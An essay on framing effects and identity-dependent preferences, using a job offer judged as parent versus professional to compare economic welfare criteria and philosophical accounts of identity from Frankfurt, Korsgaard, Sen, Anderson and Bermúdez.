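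Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest separating the options from the frame by imagining that somebody else makes the decision on the person's behalf. Anything that would stay the same can count as a feature of the options, while anything about the act of choosing belongs to the frame. If a friend decided about the job, the children would still need collecting from school, so the school run is a feature of the options. Whether the user was thinking about the children when the assistant asked concerns how the user chose, so it belongs to the frame.

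### Ranking only what the frames agree on

Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame that counts. The user refuses the job under one frame and accepts it under the other, so neither accepting nor refusing ranks above the other.

The criterion yields no recommendation here, but that doesn't mean the user is indifferent. A small pay rise should tip an indifferent person towards accepting, whereas this user might still refuse as a parent after a rise of £2,000.

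The criterion can still rule out some options. If the employer also offered the same job at a lower salary, the user would presumably never choose it over the better-paid version, so the criterion would rank the lower-paid version below the other. It can also rank some options when people can choose their hours. In the earlier example from the weighting model, the user wanted 6 extra hours a week under the parent frame and 13 under the professional frame, and under each frame they prefer options closer to that number. They therefore prefer 6 hours to 4 and 13 to 15 under both frames, but their preference between any two options from 6 to 13 hours depends on the frame.

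Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not rule out a compromise of 9 hours, even though the user would never pick it from the full range. As a professional the user prefers 9 hours to 6, and as a parent they prefer 9 to 13, so no alternative is better under both frames. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, when choices are consistent within each frame and every menu can occur under every frame, their criterion amounts to treating each frame as a separate self and counting a change as an improvement only if it is better for all of them.

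They also prove that the ranking never forms a cycle, and that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without overruling some choice the person made. The drawback is that each additional frame can remove rankings but never add any. An assistant that kept inventing questions, such as "as someone who can't stand your manager", could eventually find a frame that reversed almost any preference, so the ranking depends heavily on which frames are counted.

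### Grounds for discarding a frame

The usual reason for discarding a frame is that it misled the person about the options. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who chooses x after hearing the options described aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which does not show that they want to be run over. In both cases, an analyst can identify the bad choice from evidence about how the person took in information, without deciding what the person ought to want.

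It is difficult to say the same about "as a parent" and "as someone ambitious about your career" when the user is both. Each description is true and neither conceals an option. A true description can still mislead by making the user overlook other facts, and Bernheim and Rangel count failures of attention and memory as grounds for discarding a choice. For example, a user thinking about the children may forget the mortgage, and one thinking about promotion may forget when the after-school club closes.

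But this counts against both frames, and the remedy for both is to give the user one full list of facts and ask again under each frame. If the two answers now agree, they had differed because the frames left out relevant facts. If they still differ, the user weighed the same facts differently, so misinformation is no longer a reason to prefer either answer.

Some identity frames should be discarded. If an assistant calls a user ambitious because they once prepared slides for a sick colleague, and the user accepts the description, the user's answer rests partly on a false belief. That belief is about the user, not the job, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would need a small extension to cover it. Republicans who chose an investment because of the word "conservative" are a clearer case, since the label carried no information about the risk.

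In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that economists can identify mistakes even in apparently technical cases. He discusses an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues had people value the same investment under two descriptions. One gave the final payout (e.g. $100 becomes $197 after ten years) and the other gave the rate of return (e.g. $100 earns 7% a year for ten years). When people who misunderstood compound interest gave different values, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other.

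He seems too sceptical about that case, since someone who can't work out what 7% a year amounts to doesn't fully know what they are buying. His comparison fits the job offer better, because a user who understands the hours, the salary and the school run has no such gap in their knowledge under either frame.

Users could also choose the frame themselves, by saying whether they would rather decide as a parent or as a professional. Bernheim and Rangel call this a meta-choice and argue that it is just another choice made under a frame. A user may choose to decide as a professional because they are sitting in the office. Asking them to pick a frame for the meta-choice repeats the problem, and the answers at different levels may conflict. Giving the higher-level answer more authority requires a reason beyond the choices themselves, such as the philosophical idea that reflective endorsement matters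 more than preference.

### Learning from the people who don't switch

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with people who would choose the same way under either frame, which avoids having to pick one. Suppose researchers randomly assign similar people to hear one of the two questions about the job, and 60% accept after the career question but only 30% after the parent question. Each person answers only once, so nobody can observe who would have answered differently under the other frame.

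Now assume that nobody switches the other way, accepting as a parent but refusing as a professional. Then the 30 who accept under the parent frame would have accepted under either, and the 40 who refuse under the career frame would have refused under either. The other 30 in every 100 depend on the frame. Among the 70 consistent choosers, the share who accept is

30 ÷ (30 + 40) ≈ 43%

A majority accepted under the career frame, but most of the people whom the frame didn't affect would refuse.

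The estimate depends on the assumption about switching. Suppose 10 people in every 100 react against the wording, as some confident parents did when an advertisement told them what a responsible parent buys. The totals then stay the same only if 20 people always accept, 30 always refuse and 40 follow the frame. The share of consistent choosers who accept is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In general, ignoring people who react against the wording moves the estimate towards 50%.

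The method also assumes that consistent people choose what they really prefer, but they might make the same mistake twice. A tired user asked both questions late on a Friday may refuse both times and feel differently on Monday. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that affects every frame equally.

To draw a conclusion about all 100 people, researchers also need to know what the 30 who follow the frame prefer. The table shows how that conclusion depends on what the researchers assume.

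| Assumption | Share of all 100 who prefer the job |
|---|---|
| Some people may switch the other way | 0% to 90% |
| Nobody switches the other way | 30% to 60% |
| In addition, people who follow the frame have the same preferences, on average, as people who don't | 43% |

The last assumption is convenient but often doubtful. People may follow the frame because they are close to indifferent, while people with strong preferences ignore it. If strong preferences are more common on one side, the preferences of consistent choosers will not represent everyone else's. For a majority of all 100 to prefer the job, more than two thirds of the frame-followers would have to prefer it.

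Goldin and Reck show how much this can matter with data from an American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. When employees had to opt in, 49% joined, and when they were enrolled unless they opted out, 86% stayed in. About 63% were unaffected by the default, and 78% of those preferred to join. Among the rest, the estimated share who preferred to join was 71% after adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, but 56% in a model where people ignore the default only when enough is at stake. Both estimates imply that most employees wanted the pension, so choosing between them doesn't change the conclusion. It could in the job example, where the range of 30% to 60% includes both a minority and a majority.

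Researchers could learn more by finding something that makes people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they prefer, such as an extra day to think. Suppose acceptance then falls from 60% to 52% under the career frame and rises from 30% to 34% under the parent frame. The number who follow the frame falls from 30 to 18 in every 100. Of the 12 who have become consistent, 4 always accept and 8 always refuse, which suggests that at least some frame-followers lean towards refusing. The result provides little evidence about the 18 who still switch, because they may be the most torn.

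The user with the job offer is a frame-follower. They may be interested to learn that 43% of people whose answers don't change with the frame would accept, but they can't use that figure to decide which of their own two answers to trust. Goldin and Reck also assume that each person has a preference that stays fixed when the frame changes. If thinking as a parent changes what the user wants, not just what they choose, there may be no fixed preference to recover.

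### Three possible baselines

If neither identity frame gives a privileged answer, some other answer may be privileged. One candidate is x0, which in the weighting model is the action a person would prefer if identity played no part.

No question elicits x0 directly. In the model of Benjamin and colleagues, people have a usual level of attachment to each identity, so even an answer without a prime includes some pull from the norm. Recovering x0 from the answers requires knowing the weight on the norm in each one. Suppose the user would work 8 extra hours after the plain question and 6 after a parental cue, and the parent norm is known to be 2. Weights of 0.25 and 0.5 on the norm give an x0 of 10 hours, but weights of 0.4 and 0.6 fit the same answers equally well and give 12.

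Even a perfect measurement wouldn't establish that x0 is what the user wants. x0 has some appeal for a parent who resents the norm. But another parent may have accepted the norm because they thought hard about what they owe their children, and removing its influence would discard one of their considered views.

The unprompted answer is easier to obtain and free of the assistant's influence, which is a good reason to record it first. But the person gives it under whichever identity is usually on their mind, and the case for favouring it seems to be that that identity deserves priority. Bernheim and Rangel consider a similar rule, which favours what someone ordinarily chooses over the exceptions, and find two problems with it.

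One problem with choosing the answer that wins under the most frames is that there are many ways to count them. Of the three identity questions in the job example, two favour refusing, but adding "as someone saving for a house" could make it a draw. Counting waking hours instead would favour the professional answer for anyone who spends more time at work than with their children. Another problem is that people may decide best under unusual conditions. Someone who thinks clearly about their life only during a week's holiday each summer has some reason to trust the answer they reach then.

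The remaining candidate is to prefer the answer given by the identity that will live with the result. It has some support from the finding that people were less satisfied with a choice when a different identity was salient afterwards. This would be sensible advice for a user choosing a holiday with their children, because the user will mostly experience it as a parent. It is harder to apply to a job, partly because the choice can change the person who has to live with it.

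Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work. Policing allows very little self-direction and would frustrate her as she is now, while conservation allows some and would suit her well. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity more, and she would then be slightly better suited to policing than she now is to conservation. If she consults the person she would be in each job, she will find that she would approve of whichever one she took.

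The opposite can also happen, where a person ends up preferring whichever option she didn't choose. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Later approval is also weak evidence when the choice itself produced it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a similar concern, raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, about judging a nudge by whether the people nudged approve of it. Those people may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values. If an assistant steered the user into the job and five years of work made them more ambitious, their gratitude would not show that the assistant had read them correctly.

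### Protecting opportunity

Sugden thinks the search for the right baseline is a mistake. He argues that much of behavioural economics assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser beneath each person's errors, whose latent preferences economists could recover by removing those errors. He says psychologists can explain why choices vary with context without calling any of those choices an error. He also argues that context affects what people think matters as well as what they choose, which would explain why removing mistakes needn't leave a single preference.

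In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins discusses Thomas, whose preference about an operation changes depending on whether someone draws his attention to its benefits or its risks. His judgement about which choice would make him better off changes in the same way, so an adviser can't use that judgement to decide what to emphasise.

Sugden thinks economists should protect people's opportunities instead. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether at 75 you will want to take a world cruise or help pay your children's mortgages, but you can already see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one. He is writing about what citizens might want from markets and governments, so applying his idea to an assistant extends it. An assistant that followed it would help the user ask for a trial period, a later deadline or a four-day week, without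 trying to work out which answer was the real one.

That is good advice until the deadline arrives. One set of opportunities is clearly larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. But accepting the job gives the user more money and fewer free evenings than refusing it, so neither set contains the other. Crettez (2023) examines this difficulty in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*. Sugden has extended his criterion to compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide, but ranking economic systems doesn't settle whether the user should take the job.

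Adding options doesn't stop the question from influencing the choice either. If the employer adds a four-day week, the user may favour it as a parent and reject it as a professional. *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021) argues that Sugden largely neglects such problems of context and personal agency. It draws on the economist James Buchanan to stress people's ability to navigate their options.

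### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew keeps the conflicting preferences and combines them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he suggests that someone whose values may change should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. The person assigns each self a weight, takes the weighted average of the selves' utilities, and chooses the option with the highest expected value, given the person's current beliefs about what will happen.

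His selves are mostly a person's past, present and future, whereas the user is a parent and a professional at the same time. The same arithmetic still applies. Suppose the user values accepting the job at 2 and refusing it at 6 as a parent, but values accepting at 9 and refusing at 3 as a professional. With equal weights, accepting averages 5.5 and refusing 4.5, so they should accept. If the parent's weight rises above 0.6, they should refuse.

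This approach has an advantage over Bernheim and Rangel's criterion because it takes account of how much each answer matters and will usually produce a decision. It also makes the source of the disagreement explicit, so two friends who agree about everything in the example except the weights can see why they give different advice.

But the numbers need a common scale. A utility function represents someone's preferences equally well after we multiply all its values by the same positive number. If we halve the professional's values to 4.5 and 1.5, the professional still prefers accepting. But with equal weights, accepting now averages 3.25 and refusing 3.75, so the recommendation reverses. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to possible ways of comparing utilities between selves. The user can remember caring about both things, which may make the comparison easier than one between two strangers. But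 they have to make it at a particular moment, and how much the promotion seems to matter then may depend on whether they are at the office or putting the children to bed.

Pettigrew also shows that his rule can rank the options differently when someone describes the same decision in more detail. In his example, a person is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and will come to value an introverted or extroverted child differently as they learn more about her. If the calculation treats becoming Sophie's parent as a single outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it treats an introverted and an extroverted Sophie as separate outcomes, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. Pettigrew responds that one level of description must be privileged. Under this approach, the user could therefore do without a privileged frame but would still need a privileged description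 of the job.

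## Philosophical arguments about which identity should answer

Economists can't choose between the user's two answers about the job without a reason to trust one of them more. Philosophers have proposed several. Harry Frankfurt looks for the desire a person endorses on reflection, and Christine Korsgaard looks for something people must value to act at all. Amartya Sen thinks people should reason about which identity matters in each situation. Elizabeth Anderson argues that what counts as good reasoning depends on the identity under which a person acts, and José Luis Bermúdez doubts that a rational person must choose one frame. Parent and professional are both respectable identities, so a harder test for these views is someone who learned her most cherished identity while other people controlled her life.

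### The desire a person stands behind

In a 1971 article quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but doesn't want that desire to determine what he does. When it does, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, gives a starker case. A man who loves his son has a sudden impulse to kill him, and the impulse horrifies him. Frankfurt insists that the man has no reason to shoot, not even a weak reason that his love outweighs. The argument has four steps:

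1. People can step back from a desire and either accept it as their own or reject it.
2. A desire they reject gives them no reason to act, however strong it is.
3. A desire they accept gets some place among their priorities.
4. So what a person really wants depends on which desires they accept, not on which desire is strongest at the moment.

Frankfurt calls this acceptance "identification". It is closer to endorsement than to the strength of attachment that psychologists measure, but it doesn't always amount to approval, because he allows that people may accept a desire in "weary resignation".

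The argument works well for a desire the user disowns. If a question about ambition stirs up envy of a colleague and the user is ashamed of it, the envy shouldn't count in favour of the job. But the user accepts both the wish for free evenings and the wish for a promotion, so both belong among the user's priorities, and the four steps don't establish which should come first.

Frankfurt argues that people should be wholehearted, or roughly, fully resolved about which desire should prevail. Van Gils (2019) finds in Frankfurt's work a "Unification Ideal" that people should shape their identities into a harmonious whole. Once someone decides that being a good parent matters more, they know to go home.

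The difficulty is how to reach that decision. *Frankfurt on Caring and Wholeheartedness* describes Martin, a doctor torn between his career and his family. He has tried to spend more time at home but finds it a chore, so he resolves to start caring about his family's interests. If he succeeds, he may become wholehearted about the new balance. But he had to choose which way to change while he was still divided, so wholeheartedness could not have guided that choice.

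Critics have also asked why a desire about desires should have any special authority. If it needs the approval of a still higher desire, the series never ends, as Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt replies with a comparison to arithmetic, discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009). Someone checking a sum could go on forever, but at some point they decide that no more checking is warranted. People can commit themselves to a desire in the same way, without consulting a higher one.

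That seems a reasonable way to stop the regress, but it doesn't protect the result from salience. Someone who misreads the same 7 each time they add up a column will keep getting the same wrong total. Likewise, the user may reflect at length at home, with parenthood salient throughout, and endorse the wish for free evenings without any remaining doubt, then go to the office and endorse the wish for promotion just as firmly. In that case, endorsement depends on the frame, just as a choice between frames does.

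A defender of Frankfurt can reply that approval isn't wholehearted if it changes between home and office. As a practical check, the user could repeat the reflection over several days and in several places, and trust only the approval that persists. But a user whose approval keeps changing gets no answer. The check also favours whichever identity a person's surroundings keep bringing to mind, as counting waking hours does.

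### Identities as sources of reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) discusses practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves. According to the definition quoted in *"Practical Identity" and Morality According to Korsgaard*, a practical identity makes a person's life seem worth living and their actions worth doing. Someone who values herself as a teacher has a reason to prepare tomorrow's lesson even when she doesn't feel like it.

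From this starting point Korsgaard tries to show that everyone must value humanity:

1. People can reflect on their impulses, so they need reasons before they act on them.
2. Their reasons come from their practical identities.
3. Nobody has to be a teacher or a parent, but someone with no practical identity at all would have no reasons and could not act.
4. People need a practical identity because they are human, which for Korsgaard means being a creature that reflects and needs reasons.
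5. So anyone who treats one of their identities as a source of reasons must also value their own humanity.

Christine Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all", in a passage that Philosophy News reprints under the title *If you had no normative conception of your identity*. A further argument, that people share reasons, is meant to show that you must also value the humanity of others.

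The argument is weakest at its last step, because people can depend on something without valuing it. A doctor's work depends on illness, but the doctor doesn't have to think illness is good. Korsgaard can answer that humanity has a larger role than illness has in this example. On her view, being a parent gives the user reasons only because the user, on reflection, endorses being one. The user must therefore see their own capacity for reflection as able to make things matter, which is a way of valuing it.

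Whether this answer works depends on where reasons come from. Many philosophers would say that a hungry child gives a parent a reason to cook whether or not the parent endorses parenthood. If they are right, not all of the user's reasons come from the user's endorsement, and the argument's second premise is false.

Even if the argument succeeds, valuing humanity rules out only some of the user's options, such as taking a job that involves cheating pensioners, or leaving small children alone until nine at night. Most job offers aren't like that. A parent who works 50 hours a week and arranges good childcare respects everyone's humanity, and so does one who turns the job down. Valuing humanity therefore doesn't settle an ordinary conflict between the identities of parent and professional.

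Korsgaard accepts that practical identities conflict, and that a severe conflict can force a person to give one up, as when loyalty to a country at war turns someone against a pacifist religion. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that people make themselves into unified agents through their choices. On that view, when a user considers a job as both a parent and a professional, the decision helps determine what sort of parent and professional the user will be, rather than revealing which identity was in charge all along. This is a plausible description of large decisions, but it doesn't help the user make this one.

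### Reasoning about which identity matters

In *Identity and Violence* (2006), Sen argues that everyone belongs to many groups at once, such as a nation, a class, a profession and perhaps a religion, and that no single membership automatically takes priority. Circumstances limit which identities a person can have, but they rarely dictate how much each should count. People therefore have to decide which identities are relevant to a situation and how much weight to give them, and they can do this well or badly. Being a vegetarian matters more than being a linguist when someone is choosing a restaurant, but not when they are choosing a lecture.

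One idea Sen criticizes is that people simply discover an identity that settles what they should do. He also thinks this idea is dangerous, because leaders who want violence often persuade their followers that only one of their identities counts.

Both of the user's identities are relevant to the job, so the answer depends on how much weight each one gets. An opponent can then ask which identity the user has in mind when choosing the weights, just as one can ask which identity a person has in mind when endorsing a desire.

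Sen can answer that people don't have to reason from inside one identity at a time. He takes rationality to mean subjecting one's choices to reasoned scrutiny, which can include objections from people with different loyalties. The user could ask a childless colleague and a friend with three children to criticise both answers. Their criticism might expose a weak reason, such as an assumption that another promotion will never come up, but it doesn't guarantee that only one answer will survive.

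In *Sen's Identities*, Appiah agrees with much of this but considers it too rationalist. Sen treats identities as grounds for reasons, and Appiah argues that this leaves out the non-rational ways societies and politicians mobilise them. The objection is strong for crowds and election campaigns but weaker for one phrase in a question, because the large replications suggest that passing cues usually have little effect on behaviour.

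Sen's account also seems to assume that people can weigh their identities separately. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 why this can fail, using a case in which Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and the court would not let them combine their claims about race and sex. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, but those women were white, so hiring them didn't show that the company had treated Black women fairly.

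The user's identities may combine in a similar way. If the user is a mother, her colleagues may doubt her commitment when she leaves at five but admire a father who does the same. Asking her once "as a parent" and once "as a professional" might not bring this out. Sen could answer this by counting "working mother" as an identity in its own right, but then the user has to notice which combinations matter before she can weigh them.

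### When the identity comes before the reasoning

Sen had long criticised economists for assuming that rational people only pursue their own preferences. Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, accepts the criticism but explains the error differently. A principle of choice is a rule for what an agent should do, so people have to know who the agent is before they can apply it. The agent may be "I" or "we". People in the same situation can see themselves either way, so she concludes that what is rational for them depends on the identity under which they act.

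Her main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two colleagues each decide whether to help with a shared task. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, the helper gains nothing and the other gains 4. A colleague who asks "What should I do?" will not help, because not helping yields 4 instead of 3 if the other helps and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Two colleagues who ask "What should we do?" compare their joint results and see that they do better if both help.

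On Anderson's view, neither pair has reasoned incorrectly. The economists' rule of maximising one's own expected utility is right for people who see themselves as isolated individuals, while people who see themselves as members of a group should act on a reason that every member could act on. Pauer-Studer's *Identity, Commitment and Morality* describes this universalisation principle as Anderson's replacement for maximising expected utility.

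If all reasons depend on an identity, frame-dependent choice looks much less like an error. A user who asks what "we" should do as a family has to consider a partner's hours and the children's needs, and a user who asks what "I" should do has not necessarily forgotten them. But on this view, nobody has a reason to adopt one identity instead of another, and a loyal gang member who robs a shop can claim to be perfectly rational.

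The natural reply, which fits Anderson's Kantian principle, is to widen the group. The gang has to live alongside shopkeepers, and its members can't justify robbing them by a principle that both sides could accept. If people keep widening the group, it eventually includes everyone. This is close to Korsgaard's appeal to humanity and has the same limitation. It rules out the robbery but doesn't settle the user's decision about the job, because a community that includes both the user's family and colleagues could accept either choice.

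Pauer-Studer argues in *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason* that Sen can defend his criticism of economics without a strong Kantian position. People can keep promises or stand by a group to their own disadvantage without believing that a universal principle underlies every rational choice.

### A father and a commander

*Rational framing effects* (Bermúdez, 2022) begins with a choice from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet can't sail for Troy because the goddess Artemis has stopped the wind, and a prophet tells Agamemnon, the fleet's leader, that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia.

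As a father, Agamemnon sees sacrificing his daughter as murder, and would rather fail his ships and people than do it. As a commander, he sees the sacrifice as following Artemis's will, and would rather do it than fail them. He knows that both descriptions refer to the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, because they would form a cycle if the two descriptions were treated as one option.

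Ordinary framing effects are different. In the classic experiments, people often don't notice that two descriptions are equivalent, and they tend to back-pedal when someone points this out. Agamemnon has noticed and is still torn. Bermúdez defends the rationality of such a person with an argument along these lines:

1. People have preferences for reasons, and someone facing a complex decision should be sensitive to the full range of reasons.
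2. Some reasons have force only under a particular frame.
3. So a rational person may need to hold several frames in mind at once.
4. Someone who does this may have preferences that conflict between frames, and those preferences inherit the rationality of the process that produced them.

The user sees turning down the job as both "being there at bedtime" and "wasting a chance". The user may prefer being there at bedtime to taking the job, and taking the job to wasting a chance, while knowing that both phrases describe the same refusal.

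*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries with the article. The most direct objection comes from Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*. She argues that Agamemnon knows both frames describe the same outcome, and that this undermines the idea that his preferences apply only to the outcome as framed. Since he knows this, it seems he should hold a single view of the outcome.

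Other critics think Bermúdez has described something more familiar. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, argues that the preferences Bermúdez describes hold only when other things are equal. If nothing else differs, the user prefers an evening at home to one at work, and a promotion to no promotion. Those preferences don't contradict each other. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly suggest that people have preferences about different aspects of an outcome, and that framing affects their decisions through ordinary trade-offs.

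Bermúdez replies in *Frames and rationality* (2022) that people can't always turn reasons tied to a frame into one overall preference, because stepping back from the frame may make a reason less compelling. This has some merit, since a user who lists "bedtimes, about 150 a year" in a column beside the salary may have lost track of why bedtimes mattered. But Dohrn points out in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (2024) that the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if some reasons can't keep their force outside a frame, they may simply be unable to influence an overall preference.

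Dohrn also distinguishes how well a person explores a decision from how well their preferences guide what they do, two things that Bermúdez's argument conflates. His example is Jean Valjean in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Valjean can turn himself in and save a man who faces punishment in his place, or stay free and protect a town that depends on him. He spends a night describing the choice to himself in different ways, and Dohrn agrees that this is a rational way to explore it. But if Valjean's preferences still conflict in the morning, then whatever he does, he will prefer an alternative under some description. Bermúdez himself says ordinary cyclical preferences are irrational because they leave a person in this position.

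If Valjean acts on whichever frame is most salient at dawn, the outcome depends on an accident. If he has a good reason to make one frame salient, he can decide on that reason and no longer needs the conflicting preferences. Bermúdez told Dohrn that acting on such preferences may fall short of fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary action, but this makes the action harder to call rational.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, keep much of the appeal of Bermúdez's view but avoid this problem. They reject the assumption that a rational person can always rank two options or call them exactly equal. Their example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, is a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. His duties as a son favor supporting her, his duties as a citizen favor fighting, and he has no higher principle that reconciles them. If he chooses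 differently when the options are described differently, his choice depends on the frame, but he has never chosen an option he ranks below the other.

This also seems the better account of the user. It allows sincere answers to differ without implying that anyone has contradictory preferences, and it explains why considering the question from both frames is worthwhile, since the user can't see what is at stake from only one. Sher and McKenzie admit that it doesn't explain how people should combine conflicting values. They say that leading formal models don't address this because they assume people have already done it.

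Bermúdez offers one method, which he illustrates with two people whose car is stuck in the snow. If both dig, each gains 2. If only one digs, the digger gains 1 and the other gains 4. If neither digs, both gain nothing. Each would most like to stay warm while the other digs, but each also prefers digging together to digging alone, partly because it is fairer. Someone who notices this may realise that their favourite outcome is just as unfair as digging alone, and start asking what "we" should do.

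Without the concern for fairness, asking what "we" should do is not enough to justify both people digging, since the total gain is 5 when one person digs and only 4 when both do. The person moves from one frame to the other because of a value they already held under the first.

The user might find a similar link. Suppose that, as a professional, the user resents colleagues who leave early and expect others to finish their work. By the same standard, taking the job may be unfair to a partner who would have to do every school run. The user has then reached a parent's concern from a professional's values, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which identity the assistant mentioned. The method works only if both identities share a value that bears on the decision, and sometimes they won't.

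### Why observers misjudge the "true self"

Research on the "true self", which people think of as the deepest and most genuine part of someone, is a reason for caution when a friend who knows the user well says, "Deep down, you're a parent first." The friend may feel no such difficulty in choosing an identity, and it would be natural to give their view some weight.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to judge whether changes in someone else's behaviour reflected that person's true self. Participants were more likely to say so when the change was morally good, such as becoming kinder, than when it was bad. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that their own side approves of. In a third study, where a person's beliefs and feelings conflicted, participants tended to see the true self in whichever fitted their own values, rather than consistently choosing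 beliefs or feelings.

Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies with 803 participants, after reviewers had approved their plan for collecting the data. Participants again judged that morally good changes reflected the true self more than bad or neutral ones, and both liberals and conservatives again favoured changes that matched their own views. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, recommended the result as a successful replication.

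One reviewer, Sergio Barbosa, noted that participants had stated their politics before making the judgments, so some may have tried to give answers that matched. He thought the effects were too solid for this to change them much. The same concern arises whenever researchers ask about identity first.

Researchers have also studied what makes someone seem like a different person. In *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, Everett, Skorburg and Livingston review evidence that people usually think losing moral traits changes a person more than losing memories does. Children aged 8 to 10 and Buddhist monks in India show the same pattern. Critics argue that participants mean only that the person has become less like their old self. Everett and colleagues reply that participants also felt weaker duties towards a partner who had lost their moral conscience than towards one who had lost their memories. On either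 interpretation, people treat moral traits as especially central.

Observers in these studies were not asked to choose between two roles, but the findings suggest how the friend may have reached the verdict. Most people admire devotion to children more than ambition, so the friend may see the parent as the real user because the friend approves of the parent. A friend who admired achievement might be just as sure that the user was "really" a professional.

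The studies suggest that observers rely on their own idea of what is good when they judge which side of someone is the true self. When a liberal and a conservative hear about the same change in the same person and disagree about whether it reveals the true self, they can't both have learned the answer from that person. The friend could object that most people care about being good, so they would probably endorse their better side. That would be a fair guess if observers used the user's idea of what is good instead of their own.

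An observer can still have useful evidence. For example, a friend may remember that the user was miserable in a previous job with long hours, even if the user has forgotten. The user can check a claim like "You hated those late nights," but a friend who says "deep down, you're a parent" may only be revealing what the friend admires.

### An identity learned under subordination

Suppose Anna grew up in a town where girls left school at 14 and earned praise for putting men's wishes before their own. At 40, she thinks of herself above all as a loyal wife, an identity she has considered carefully and is proud of. She also keeps the accounts for the family shop and enjoys the work. A local firm offers to train her as a bookkeeper. She would refuse when thinking of herself as a wife, because her husband dislikes the idea, but is tempted when thinking of herself as someone who is good with numbers.

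Frankfurt's view favours the refusal, because Anna endorses being a loyal wife and he holds that how a person acquired an attitude doesn't determine whether it is theirs. "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves," he writes. But the people who taught Anna to obey also taught her the standards by which she judges obedience, so the more completely they succeeded, the more wholehearted her endorsement will be. Acceptance can also be weary resignation, so even a woman who had merely stopped objecting might count as speaking for herself.

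Frankfurt's defenders reply that everyone learned their standards from somebody, including a parent who approves of being a parent. If Anna's history disqualifies her endorsement, other people will have to decide what she wants, which is what happened to her as a girl. Frankfurt's account is also about what makes an attitude a person's own, not whether the arrangement that produced it was fair, so Anna's loyalty can be her own even if the town wronged her. But that doesn't show that acting on it would be good for her.

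Korsgaard's view is more useful here than it was for the parent and the professional. If Anna must value her own humanity, she can't consistently treat her wishes as counting for less than her husband's just because she is a woman. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill made a similar Kantian criticism of a wife who always defers to her husband, arguing that she fails to understand or properly value her own moral rights. Anna could accept this and remain a loyal wife, since loyalty doesn't require one partner always to give way. She might still refuse the training, perhaps because the shop needs her. Korsgaard's argument challenges one of Anna's reasons but doesn't determine her choice. It will persuade her only if she accepts that her reasons depend on her humanity, but she may believe that they come from God.

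Sen would remind Anna that she is also a bookkeeper, a friend and a citizen. He has also written that people who are deprived for a long time often come to want only what seems possible, so he would not take her contentment at face value. Because he emphasizes choice, he would consider what she could actually do. If refusing is the only way to keep her home, she has had little chance to choose among her identities.

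Anderson's account gives different results depending on which group Anna has in mind. If "we" means the family as her husband runs it, with his wishes defining what is good for it, deference may look rational. If it means a partnership of equals, a principle that only wives must give way is hard to justify to both members. Anna might also see herself as one of many women in the town who had to leave school early, and ask what "we" should put up with. That could change what seems reasonable to her even if the offer stayed the same. But she would first have to identify with those women, and the account gives her no reason to do so that doesn't already assume a wider identity.

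Bermúdez would have Anna consider the training both as a wife and as a bookkeeper. This could help if she can imagine the second life vividly enough for its reasons to influence her. He also requires that frames not depend on false beliefs, which would seem to exclude a refusal based on the belief that women can't handle complicated accounts. However, Dohrn notes that Bermúdez lets the standard for factual truth vary with context, so a prophecy can count as fact for Agamemnon if his community accepts it. By that standard, a belief that kept women out of work in Anna's town could count as fact because the town accepted it. The requirement would protect her better if it depended on what is true rather than on what her community accepts.

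Research on the true self gives outsiders reason to be cautious about deciding the matter for Anna. An observer who believes in equality will probably feel sure that the real Anna wants the training, while a traditional neighbour will feel equally sure that the real Anna is a wife. In exploratory analyses, Lee and Feldman also found that people were more likely to attribute behaviour to the true self when it fitted social norms. In Anna's case, that tendency would favour the identity her town taught her.

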